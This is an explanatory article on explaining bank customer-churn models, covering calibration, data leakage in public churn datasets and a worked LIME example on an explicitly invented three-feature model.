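# Explainable AI for predicting customer churn in retail banking: LIME, SHAP and interpretable models

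## Churn scores and the two ways to explain them

Customer churn is the loss of existing customers. In retail banking it usually means that customers close an account or move their business to a competitor, although the exact definition varies between banks and studies. Many banks train machine-learning models on past customer records to estimate which current customers are likely to leave, so that staff can contact them in time. Some of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow how they reach an estimate. Explainable AI tries to address this problem, and churn researchers mostly use two of its methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Analysts apply these methods to a trained model to estimate how much each item of customer information contributed to its output. A bank can also choose a model that people can understand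 directly, though it may be less accurate.

Banks predict churn because replacing a customer costs more than keeping one. Industry estimates put the difference at five to seven times, according to *Calibrated, cost-sensitive, explainable ensemble learning for customer churn prediction in retail banking* (Karim, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine models on a public dataset of 10,000 bank customers. Retention budgets can't cover every customer, so a bank mostly wants a ranking of whom to call first. The tools for this are the older kind of AI, which takes a table of customer data and outputs one number for each customer. That kind is still the most widely adopted in finance, at 75% against 71% for generative AI in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*.

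### From a customer record to a flag

A customer record lists items such as age, balance and number of products, and each item that goes into the model is called a feature. To train a model, a developer supplies the records of past customers and whether each one left, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The developer holds back some customers for testing, because a model's fit to the customers it was trained on is a poor guide to how well it will score new ones. Karim and colleagues trained on 8,000 customers and tested on the other 2,000.

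A made-up model shows the mechanics. Its numbers come from no bank and no dataset. It has three yes/no features, and its churn score, the estimated chance of leaving on a scale from 0 to 1, is a sum:

score = 0.10 + 0.15 if over 50 + 0.10 if inactive + 0.05 if holding one product + 0.20 if both over 50 and inactive

Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of customer:

| Over 50 | Inactive | One product | Score |
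|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.10 |
| no | no | yes | 0.15 |
| no | yes | no | 0.20 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.25 |
| yes | no | no | 0.25 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.30 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.55 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.60 |

The example customer, in the last row, meets every condition and scores 0.60. The 0.20 term is an interaction that applies only when the age and inactivity conditions both hold, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Terms like this cause most of the difficulty in explaining scores.

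To turn scores into decisions, the bank picks a threshold and flags every customer whose score is at or above it. A threshold of 0.50 flags the last two rows of the table, and a threshold of 0.25 flags the last five.

Karim and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 real customers, 407 of whom left. At a threshold of 0.50, their best model flagged 607 customers, of whom 309 left and 298 stayed, and it missed 98 leavers. Raising the threshold to 0.62 reduced the number flagged to 413, of whom 264 left and 149 stayed, but increased the number of missed leavers to 143.

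Which threshold is better depends on what the two mistakes cost. Karim and colleagues assumed that a missed leaver costs ten times as much as a wasted offer, a round number that they did not measure at any bank. For a customer whose chance of leaving is p, staying silent then costs 10p on average and making contact costs 1 − p, so contact pays whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. (This takes for granted that contact saves the leaver, which is generous.)

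### How good is a score?

Accuracy, the share of customers a model classifies correctly, is nearly useless for judging churn models. In the test set just described, predicting that everyone stays is 79.65% accurate but identifies no leavers. Karim and colleagues' best model reached 80.2% at a threshold of 0.50. Their logistic regression reached only 72.65% but identified 73% of the leavers.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Precision is the share of flagged customers who leave, which was 309 out of 607, or 51%, at the 0.50 threshold. Recall is the share of leavers whom the model flags, which was 309 out of 407, or 76%, at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.62 increased precision to 64% and lowered recall to 65%. The paper also lists a cost-based threshold of 0.265, with exactly the same precision and recall as at 0.50. A threshold that much lower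 should flag more customers, so the repeated figures are probably a mistake.

Two other measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, don't depend on a threshold. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver scores higher than a randomly chosen stayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best model reached 0.867 and logistic regression 0.791. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and guessing scores roughly the share of leavers, here 0.20. The best model reached 0.714 and logistic regression 0.533.

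PR-AUC is more informative than ROC-AUC when few customers leave. Suppose 100 of 10,000 customers leave, and a model catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 who stay. That adds 495 false alarms, so only about one in six flagged customers is a leaver, even though the model's ROC curve looks excellent.

A model is well calibrated if, among customers who score 0.3, about 30% leave. Halving every score would not change the ranking or either AUC figure, but it would make the scores poorly calibrated, and any calculation of whether an offer is worth its price would become unreliable.

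Ordinary modelling choices can distort scores in this way. Karim and colleagues gave leavers extra weight in training because there were few of them, and at this churn rate the standard weighting is about four to one. Such weighting should multiply the odds in each score by about four, which would turn a true chance of 0.09 into a score of about 0.28. That is close to 0.265, the lowest-cost threshold their search found. A customer with a score of 0.265 in that model was probably about 8% likely to leave.

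The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, supports the same conclusion. Lower is better, and the weighted logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.188, worse than the 0.162 from giving every customer the same churn score of 0.204. Karim and colleagues describe class weighting as preserving calibration, but these figures are evidence against that. They later refitted their best model's scores to observed frequencies, which is the usual way to correct poor calibration.

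### Three kinds of model

Logistic regression is the traditional choice. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of leaving, so each weight multiplies the odds by the same factor for every customer. This makes the model easy to read but limits it. Among customers with several products in the invented example, inactivity raises a younger customer's probability of leaving from 0.10 to 0.20, and being over 50 raises an active customer's from 0.10 to 0.25. A logistic regression that matched those numbers would give an inactive customer over 50 a probability of 0.43, while the invented model gives 0.55. To capture the difference, someone has to suspect that age and inactivity interact and add that interaction by hand.

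A decision tree is a set of nested questions. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the model-risk group at the US bank Wells Fargo, describes how the standard algorithm builds one. It starts with all customers in one group, tries every feature and cut-off, and keeps the split that leaves the two new groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the outcomes. It is 0.32 for a group in which 20% leave and 0 for a group in which all stay or all leave. The algorithm then splits each new group in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth. A customer's score is the share of leavers in their final group. The invented model would fit in a tree with eight end groups, one for each row of the table, and the algorithm would find the interaction without anyone specifying it. However,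 a small change in the data can produce a very different tree.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small trees. The algorithm first scores every customer at the overall churn rate. It then computes each customer's error, which is the outcome (1 for leaving, 0 for staying) minus the current score. With a starting score of 0.20, a leaver's error is 0.80 and a stayer's is −0.20. The algorithm fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running total, recomputes the errors and repeats, often hundreds of times. The running total is in log-odds, so it converts into a probability as in logistic regression. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions, and Karim and colleagues' best model was a LightGBM.

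A single small tree is easy to read, but nobody can read the sum of several hundred, in which the same feature recurs with different cut-offs and in combination with different features. Banks accept this because the scores are usually better. In a mortgage example from Hu and colleagues, boosted trees reached a ROC-AUC of 0.865 against 0.799 for logistic regression, although the regression used six hand-picked predictors and the trees used all 54. Gradient boosting was also the most common model type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, accounting for 32% of all reported uses.

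### Explaining a model afterwards, or reading it directly

A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from input to output. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that includes both functions too complicated for anyone to understand and functions that their owners keep secret. Banks encounter both, since a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey came from outside suppliers.

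One way to make such a model's output understandable is post hoc explanation, in which an analyst leaves the model as it is and uses another method, such as LIME or SHAP, to work out what drives its scores. These methods use the model's scores for altered records. Suppose the invented formula were hidden and an analyst could only submit customer records and see the scores. Making the example customer younger lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.25, a drop of 0.35. Making the customer active lowers it by 0.30, and adding a product lowers it by 0.05. Those drops add up to 0.70, yet the customer scores only 0.50 more than someone who meets none of the conditions. The difference arises because 0.20 of the score depends on both age and inactivity, so it is counted twice. Any method that attributes a score to single features needs a rule for this shared part, and the analyst or the software has to choose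 the rule because the model does not determine it.

The other way is to use an interpretable model, one whose full calculation a person can read. Examples are a short decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The invented formula also qualifies, and it shows the 0.20 as a joint effect, so nobody has to divide it. The explanation of such a model is the calculation itself, whereas a post hoc explanation is a separate, simpler account that can misstate the calculation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on bank supervision, lists this risk first among the known limits of post hoc techniques.

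The line between the two is less clear than the terms suggest. Lecture slides from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a course at LMU Munich, point out that a linear model with many features and interactions is hard to read, and so is a very deep tree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules in mind. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, notes that even with a readable model, someone still has to tell the right person the relevant part. Researchers also disagree about the terms themselves. Zschech and colleagues quote some who treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and others who treat them as near opposites.

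Post hoc explanation is the more common approach in practice. In the Bank of England's survey, 64% of the firms using AI used SHAP. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes this preference to the assumption that an interpretable model must perform worse. Researchers can test that assumption on churn data by measuring how much performance, if any, an interpretable model loses.

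### Who is asking, and about what

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation shows why one customer received a particular score, such as 0.60, and a global explanation shows what drives the model's scores overall. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (Gaddamwar, 2026) presents both for the same phone-company data. Length of relationship, total charges and month-to-month contracts topped the global ranking, and separate SHAP and LIME breakdowns explained the scores of individual subscribers.

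The two can differ a great deal. If only 2% of a bank's customers were over 50 and inactive, the 0.20 term in the invented model would count for very little in a global ranking, but it would still be the largest single item in the example customer's score. The global ranking would therefore be of little use to this customer's adviser.

The modeller mostly wants the global view, to check that the model relies on sensible features and to catch any that should not be there. The relationship manager, who looks after the customer, wants a short local view. For the example customer, the useful item is inactivity, because the manager can try to change it but cannot change the customer's age. Even then, the explanation only accounts for the score and does not establish why the customer might leave.

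An auditor or independent validator has to be able to challenge a model they did not build. They need the global view, documentation of the model's assumptions and limits, and some assurance that generating an explanation again next month will give the same result. A readable model has an advantage because the auditor can recompute any score by hand.

Customers rarely see their churn scores, and the law determines when they have a right to an explanation. If they do get one, a list of attributions is probably the wrong format. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, may suit laypeople better. For the example customer, the counterfactual would be that the score would have been 0.30 instead of 0.60 if the account had been in use. Testing with people is needed to find out whether they understand such statements. In *Credit where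 credit is due* (2025), a study of explanations of AI in lending, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority assessed readers' comprehension separately from their confidence, which is sensible because people can easily feel sure of an explanation they have misread.

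## Customer records, churn labels and data leakage

LIME and SHAP explain a model's scores, so faults in its training data carry over into the explanations. Suppose a bank trains a churn model on activity records that it pulls in December, and the customers who left closed their accounts between March and November. Every leaver is inactive by December, because a closed account has no transactions. The model learns to rely heavily on inactivity and does very well on test customers from the same records. SHAP then attributes most of each leaver's score to inactivity, which correctly describes the model. But an adviser needs the warning in February, when the leavers were still using their accounts and the model would miss them.

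Data leakage occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available when the bank makes a real prediction. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, cites a survey that found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. To check for leakage, a researcher needs to know where the records came from, when the bank measured each feature and when each customer left. The two public files that most bank churn studies use come with almost none of this information.

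### Where ChurnModelling.csv came from

The first file is ChurnModelling.csv, which Karim and colleagues used. It has one row for each of 10,000 customers and contains no dates. After they removed the row number, customer ID and surname, ten features remained: credit score, country (France, Germany or Spain), gender, age, years with the bank, balance, number of products, credit-card ownership, active membership and estimated salary. The label, a column named Exited, marks 2,037 customers (20.37%) as having left.

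Accounts of the dataset's origin disagree. Karim and colleagues attribute it to a single anonymised European institution, but the source they cite is only an upload on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles* (2026) and Maven Analytics' *Bank Customer Churn* also refer to an unnamed European bank. Nick McCullum's programming tutorial, *Outlining Our Data Set and Business Problem*, calls the institution "hypothetical". The most careful check is in *TabReD* (2024), for which Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that machine-learning researchers commonly use. They list this one as "Unknown source (may be synthetic)" and found no licence. It is one of 13 datasets that they either could not trace or knew to be synthetic but found no account of how they were made.

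Two columns give some reason to doubt that the records are real. Years with the bank run from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.9, which is what evenly spread random numbers between 0 and 10 would give. A real bank whose customers average 39 years of age should have many who joined more than ten years ago. The estimated salaries take 9,999 different values among 10,000 customers, according to OpenML's *shrutime* (2023), a copy in a public data repository. Real salaries tend to repeat, though the bank may have produced these estimates with its own model, which would explain the lack of repetition. None of this proves that someone generated the file, since a bank could have disguised real records before releasing them. But nobody has named the bank, and an artificial or heavily altered file looks more likely than a plain extract of customer records.

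That limits what an explanation can show. Karim and colleagues report that age, number of products and active membership lead the SHAP ranking, but this finding is about this file. If someone generated the file, the SHAP ranking reflects whatever pattern they put in. The file can still be used to compare models, since they all use the same rows, but it is poor evidence about why people leave banks.

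Its label is also vague. OpenML's description defines a leaver as a customer who closed the account, and the FT-Transformer paper adds that this happened "within the observation period", but the file defines no such period. The only explanation of active membership in the column notes of Baselight's copy, *Churn for Bank Customers*, is that active customers are less likely to leave. Nobody can tell whether the bank recorded activity before or after the leavers left. Rubachev and colleagues did not include the file among the 11 datasets in which they identified leaks, but without dates they could not have found a leak of this kind.

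Telecom researchers have better data. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) uses three public datasets from real operators and keeps two fictional teaching datasets mainly for comparison with earlier studies. One of the teaching datasets had two columns giving the customer's reason for leaving, which the company could only have known after the customer left, so the researchers dropped them.

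### The credit-card file and its twelve months

The second public file, BankChurners.csv, covers 10,127 credit-card customers, of whom 16.07% left. Baselight's *Credit Card Customers* reproduces the original Kaggle description, in which the uploader reports taking the data from a website that teaches people to solve business problems. The description includes no bank name or dates. *Prediction of Churning Credit Card Customers* (2020), a copy of the file in the research archive Zenodo, cites only the Kaggle page.

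One leak in the file comes from two of its 23 columns, which hold the output of a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that someone had already run to predict churn. Baselight's *Predicting Credit Card Customer Attrition* lists one of them among the ordinary columns. A researcher who leaves them in gives the new model another model's predictions. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public loan-default data, rejected two datasets because a feature gave away the label and a third because a rule had generated the label. Churn researchers generally drop the Naive Bayes columns. Neither Peng, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Research on customer churn prediction and model interpretability analysis*, nor Chojecki, Sawicki and Solawa, in *Explaining Credit Card Customers churns*, list them among their features.

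The timing of the other columns is harder to judge. The file gives each customer's number of transactions, total spending, inactive months and contacts with the bank over what R Documentation's *churnCredit* calls the "last 12 months", but it does not specify when those months end. Chojecki and colleagues take the label to mean that the customer closed the card service, and the file does not give dates for the closures either.

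The twelve months may end before the bank began counting closures, in which case a low transaction count is an early warning of churn. They may instead end on the day the file was extracted. A customer who closed a card three months before that day would then have nine months of purchases, while a customer who stayed would have twelve, so the lower count would be partly a result of leaving. A model trained on such data would learn that a low transaction count predicts churn, and an explanation that ranked transaction count first would reflect this leakage.

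The column ranges give limited evidence on whether some transaction counts are low because the customer had already left. A preview of the file on the data-sharing site Hugging Face shows that every customer had held the card for at least 13 months, so no count is low merely because the card was new. Peng and colleagues list between 10 and 139 transactions per customer and at most six inactive months. If the file included people who had closed their cards early in the twelve months, some of them should have seven or more inactive months. The six-month maximum therefore suggests that the file leaves them out, although the bank may have counted inactive months only while a card was open. Customers who left in the last six months could still be in the file with shortened counts.

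Chojecki and colleagues found that about 0.58% of the customers, or roughly 59 people, had contacted the bank six times in the year, and all of them left. They suggest that the file is unbalanced for this feature or that the sixth contact is a breaking point in the relationship. A simpler possibility is that the count includes the cancellation itself, because customers usually contact the bank to cancel a card. The unpaid balance may also reflect the cancellation, since people normally pay off a card when they close it.

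These columns matter because explanations of models trained on this file rank them highly. Peng and colleagues' SHAP analysis put transaction count first, followed by transaction amount and unpaid balance, and closing a card would by itself lower all three. Their model's ROC-AUC was 0.99, against 0.867 for the best model on ChurnModelling.csv. Their test set of 3,039 customers kept the natural share of leavers, so artificial customers in it can't account for the figure. A leak would separate leavers from stayers this clearly, but an artificial teaching file might too.

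Some data is recorded after a customer has decided to leave but before she closes her card. For example, she might move most of her spending to a rival's card in August and close the old one in November. Her transaction count falls before she closes the card, so this is not leakage in the strict sense. But she made the decision in August, and a model that depends on the autumn decline would alert the bank too late to be useful. The explanation would describe her departure while it was under way but give little indication of why it began.

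The data description explains what the columns measure but not when they were measured relative to account closure. With each leaver's closing date, an analyst could recompute every count to stop, for example, three months before closure, and check how much the 0.99 score fell. Outside researchers can't do this because the file has no closing dates. The near-perfect score makes a leak or an artificial file somewhat more likely, and in either case the transaction ranking would reflect BankChurners.csv more than the behaviour of cardholders.

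*EventGPT* (2026) shows how dated banking histories can reveal such a fault. Its transaction tables end on 31 December 2022, but its churn label depends on later transactions. The tables contain none for January 2023, so 99.1% of that month's records are labelled as churn, compared with 12.7% to 20.4% in other months. A model could predict these labels by inferring the month from the time since a customer's first transaction. With January included, a version of the model trained on aligned time windows scored 0.910 and one trained on random windows scored 0.830. Without January, both reached 0.93, so the apparent advantage of aligned windows came from that month. An explanation of a model that used this shortcut would probably rank time since first transaction highly, and a reader could easily mistake that for a finding about loyalty.

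### Leakage during data preparation

Even clean records can cause data leakage if the researcher prepares them in the wrong order. Scaling is the mildest case. It subtracts a feature's mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which puts features such as balance and age on comparable scales. If the researcher computes the mean before setting the test customers aside, those customers slightly influence the training data. Karim and colleagues list this among the common ways that churn studies overstate their results.

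Oversampling before the data is split into training and test sets can cause worse leakage. Few customers leave, so many researchers add artificial leavers with SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). SMOTE takes a real leaver, finds a similar one and creates a new customer at some point between them. From a leaver aged 50 with a balance of 40,000 and another aged 54 with 60,000, it might create one aged 52 with 50,000. If the researcher does this before the split, the 54-year-old may land in the test set while the artificial 52-year-old lands in the training set. The model has then trained on a near-copy of a customer who is supposed to be new to it.

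Roy measured both effects on a public file of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company, using ten kinds of model and 15 random splits. Scaling before the split gave an average F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are, of 0.5745, against 0.5744 in the correct order. Applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.84. Roy's headline figure of 13.1 points is lower because it averages these runs with others that used class weighting, which creates no artificial customers and showed no inflation. About 36% of the artificial training customers were blends that involved test customers. The inflation also appeared on a second telecom file and on a bank churn file.

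Near-copies are probably only part of the explanation. Applying SMOTE before splitting the data also adds artificial leavers to the test set, which raises the share of leavers from about 27% to half. F1 rises with that share even if the model gets no better. A model that catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 27% of stayers has an F1 of about 0.63 at the natural share and 0.77 when half the customers are leavers. Roy's logistic regression went from 0.63 to 0.78, so the changed mix could account for nearly all of its gain. Neural networks and most of the tree-based models gained 23 to 30 points, which is harder to explain by the mix alone.

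This kind of leakage harms explanations indirectly, because people trust a model's attributions more when it appears to find nearly every leaver. Unlike a mistimed transaction count, it doesn't make explanations highlight a particular wrong feature.

The choice of which columns to keep can also change the explanation. In the credit-card file, the number of transactions and the amount spent rise and fall together. Chojecki and colleagues dropped the number of transactions as redundant, and the amount spent became the most important feature in both of their tree-based models. Peng and colleagues kept both columns, and the number of transactions ranked first. The "main driver of churn" in each study therefore depends partly on which columns the researchers kept.

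### What counts as leaving

An explanation also depends on how churn is defined, which varies between studies. Where a contract exists, the usual label is closing the account or the card. Elsewhere, researchers have to infer churn from inactivity. Mufti, Hammad and colleagues (2026) did this with bookings from a car-wash service in *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification*. They summarised each customer's behaviour over 30 days and counted the customer as churned if they made no booking in the next 30 days. They note that many churn studies leave both periods undefined. Their design avoids the ambiguity of the credit-card file because every feature comes from before the period that determines the label. However, it may count someone who washes their car every six weeks as churned.

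For a bank, defining churn as account closure has the opposite problem, because it misses clients who have moved most of their business elsewhere. In *Beyond Churn*, Chopra, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Royal Bank of Canada point out that competitors can win a client's savings and investments even though the client never closes the everyday account. Earlier research called this partial defection. A closure label counts these clients as stayers, so a model learns to treat their behaviour as a sign of loyalty, and its explanations reflect the same mistake. Chopra and colleagues instead predicted whether a client would send money to an outside institution within 90 days.

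| Data | A customer counts as leaving by | Period | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChurnModelling.csv | closing the account | not stated | 20.4% |
| Credit-card file | closing the card service | not stated | 16.1% |
| Car-wash bookings (Mufti and colleagues) | making no booking | next 30 days | 39.5% |
| Royal Bank of Canada (Chopra and colleagues) | moving any money to another institution | next 90 days | 5.3% of test records |

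The last label has no minimum amount, so a small transfer counts as much as a transfer of a client's life savings. Of the 7,893 positive cases in the test data, about 31% involved less than $500 and only 12% involved $12,500 or more. Chopra and colleagues describe the label as a way to detect the start of external activity, but it also covers clients who have been making the same transfer every month for years.

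### Dated records at the Royal Bank of Canada

The Royal Bank of Canada study uses 595,220 client-months, each a snapshot of one client at the end of one month. Each snapshot has 346 features covering balances, products, past transfers, recent trends, economic conditions and competitors' offers. Chopra and colleagues built all the features from information available by the snapshot date. They trained an XGBoost model on January to March 2025, left out April to June, and evaluated it on July to September.

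The three-month gap matters because each label depends on transfers made after the snapshot, which for a March snapshot means transfers up to late June. Without the gap, the outcome period for the last training records would overlap with the start of the evaluation period.

About one record in twenty was positive, so random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.05. Chopra and colleagues' model reached 0.823. At the threshold they chose, its precision was 86.4% and its recall 75.1%. They report that the 5% of records with the highest scores contained 78.7% of all positive records, although the precision they give for that group implies 77.8%. A perfect ranking would have put about 95% there. They did not check calibration, so they treat the scores as a ranking and not as probabilities.

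The July-to-September records were split at random into a validation set, used to tune the model and choose the threshold, and a test set for the final figures. Unless each client's records were kept together, one client's July snapshot could be in the validation set and the August snapshot in the test set, with similar features and largely overlapping 90-day outcomes. The test set would then be less independent than it looks. The resulting bias is probably small, because the model was not trained on either set, but a test on later months would have been more convincing. Rubachev and colleagues found that switching from random to time-based splits changed which methods performed best.

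The economic features have a problem like the one in *EventGPT*. Interest rates and inflation are the same for every client in a given month, and the training data cover three months. Each therefore takes at most three values, enough to tell January from March but not to learn how clients respond to interest rates. If one of them ranked highly, it would be unsafe to interpret that ranking as an effect of the economy.

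The leading feature was the number of different outside institutions to which a client had sent money over the previous three and six months. The bank knows this number on the snapshot date, so using it isn't leakage. Its lead does suggest that much of the model's success comes from recognising clients who already move money elsewhere and will do so again. Chopra and colleagues warn against reading the feature as a cause, and they have no data on uplift, meaning whether contacting such clients would keep their money.

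The ranking multiplies each client's score by a second model's estimate of the amount at stake, to put the largest risks first. A client with a score of 0.90 and a predicted outflow of $50,000 ranks above one with 0.95 and $5,000. The second model identified only 39% of the outflows of $12,500 or more as that large, so the ranking probably undervalues some of the clients the bank would most want to keep.

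The paper calls its system explainable, but it ranks features by XGBoost's built-in importance scores, not SHAP. These scores typically measure how much each feature's splits improved the model's fit during training. They describe the model as a whole and have no direction, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular client's score. A relationship manager with a flagged client would learn that past transfers matter to the model in general, but not how much they contributed to that client's score.

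## How LIME explains one customer's score

LIME estimates how much each feature raised or lowered one customer's score, which the Royal Bank of Canada's feature ranking could not show. The method relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave simply among customers who resemble this one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method with tests on text and images, and the public software also handles tables. The procedure has five steps:

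1. Make altered copies of the customer by changing some features at random.
2. Submit each copy to the black-box model and record its score.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the customer.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the recorded scores, so that it errs least on the copies with the largest weights.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

The copies are not real customers, so there is no record of whether they left the bank, and LIME does not use real outcomes in the fit.

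### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues write the search for the best simple model as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here x is the customer, f is the black-box model and g is a candidate simple model from a permitted set G, such as all linear models. The fidelity loss, L, measures how badly g imitates f around the customer. The complexity penalty, Ω(g), is larger for models that are harder to read. The explanation, ξ(x), is the g with the smallest total. For linear models the fidelity loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

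$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each copy appears in two forms. The black box scores z, which has ordinary values such as an age and a balance. The simple model gets z′, a row of ones and zeros where 1 means the copy still matches the customer on that feature. The kernel, π, turns the distance D between customer and copy into a weight. An identical copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width, σ, sets how fast it falls.

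In the 2016 paper, the penalty is zero for up to K features and infinite for more, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on models whose workings were known. These models used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a model uses, but it doesn't test whether the weights LIME gives those features are the right size.

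### How the software handles a customer table

A word is either present or absent in a review, but a balance has no natural yes-or-no coding. By default, according to its documentation, the LIME Python package splits every numeric feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so each range holds about a quarter of the customers. Suppose the cut-offs for age are 33, 40 and 50, and the customer is 56. A copy aged 62 is coded 1 for age because it falls in the same range as the customer, and a copy aged 47 is coded 0.

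To make a copy, the software picks a range for each numeric feature at random, in proportion to how common that range is in the training data, and then draws a number from within it. For a categorical feature such as country, it picks a value at random, in proportion to how common that value is.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this procedure mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They found that if the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature the model doesn't use gets a weight of about zero. They also proved that two customers who fall in the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies. With the cut-offs above, customers aged 51 and 85 would get the same explanation if their other ranges matched, even if their scores were far apart, while customers aged 49 and 51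 could get quite different explanations.

The default kernel makes the neighbourhood much wider than the word "local" suggests. The distance is the square root of the number of features on which the copy and the customer differ, and the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the total number of features. The package's code, reproduced in *lime tabular*, also takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which is equivalent to making the width 1.4 times larger. A copy that differs from the customer on every feature therefore still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. Close matches are also rare. With ten numeric features in quartiles, the average copy shares two or three ranges with the customer, and only about 18 of the default 5,000 copies would share seven or more.

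With a neighbourhood this wide, each coefficient is approximately the average score of the copies in the customer's range minus the average score of the copies outside it.

### The invented model, worked through

A reader can run LIME by hand on the three-feature model from the first section, in which being both over 50 and inactive adds an extra 0.20. If half of the bank's customers meet each condition, all eight combinations are equally common among the copies. With every copy weighted equally at first, the four combinations over 50 average 0.425 and the other four average 0.175, so the coefficient for age is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.20 for inactivity and 0.05 for holding one product. The intercept, which is the linear model's score for a copy that matches the customer on none of the three features, is 0.05.

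For the example customer, who meets all three conditions, the linear model predicts 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.55. The black box gives 0.60.

The interaction between age and inactivity causes the gap. Being over 50 adds 0.35 to an inactive customer's score but only 0.15 to an active customer's. A linear model has only one weight for age, and the best choice is the average, 0.25. The best weight for inactivity is likewise 0.20, the average of 0.30 and 0.10. The linear fit is 0.05 too low when both conditions hold or neither does, and 0.05 too high when exactly one holds.

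A narrower kernel changes the explanation. When σ is very small, only copies identical to the customer and copies that differ on one feature have any real influence. Copies that differ only in age are still inactive, so LIME attributes the full 0.35 to age. Copies that differ only in activity are still over 50, so LIME attributes 0.30 to inactivity.

| Kernel | Age | Inactivity | One product | Intercept | Prediction for the customer |
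|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies equal | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| Software default (width 1.30) | 0.265 | 0.215 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.564 |
| Width 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.276 | 0.050 | −0.055 | 0.597 |
| Extremely narrow | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.050 | −0.100 | 0.600 |

The last row reproduces the customer's score exactly, but it counts the 0.20 interaction twice, as changing one feature at a time did in the first section. It predicts −0.05 for a younger, active customer with one product, which is impossible for a probability, while the black box gives 0.15. The first row is slightly wrong everywhere, including for the customer. Each row is the best linear summary of a different neighbourhood, but no linear summary can show that 0.20 of the score depends on both conditions together.

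The explanation also depends on the bank's other customers, because the software generates the copies using how often each value occurs among those customers. If only 10% of customers were inactive and all copies counted equally, the coefficient for age would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the model and the customer were the same.

### What the relationship manager sees

The software's output is a bar chart with the model's score beside it. At the default settings, the chart for the example customer would hold this information:

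| Model's score: 0.60 | Weight |
|---|---|
| Age over 50 | +0.26 |
| Account inactive | +0.21 |
| One product | +0.05 |

Positive bars show what pushes the score towards leaving, and negative bars show what pushes it towards staying. The bar for inactivity means that inactive copies scored about 0.21 higher than active ones, with closer copies given somewhat more weight. If this customer started using her account again, her own score would fall by 0.30, not 0.21. A manager can get that number by having someone change the activity entry in her record and score it again, which takes a single query and no linear model.

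The bars don't have to add up to the customer's score. Here they add up to 0.52, and the intercept, which the chart leaves out, brings the total to 0.56. The remaining 0.04 is error in LIME's fit.

It is easy to mistake the cut-offs in a LIME chart for cut-offs in the model. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues, 2021) applied LIME to models that predict default on loans from the US platform Lending Club. One borrower's chart listed total payments above $13,550.68 as a reason to expect full repayment, and the paper describes that figure as a value the model used in its decision. With LIME's default settings, the figure is a quartile boundary that LIME computed from the training data, and the model may have no cut-off there.

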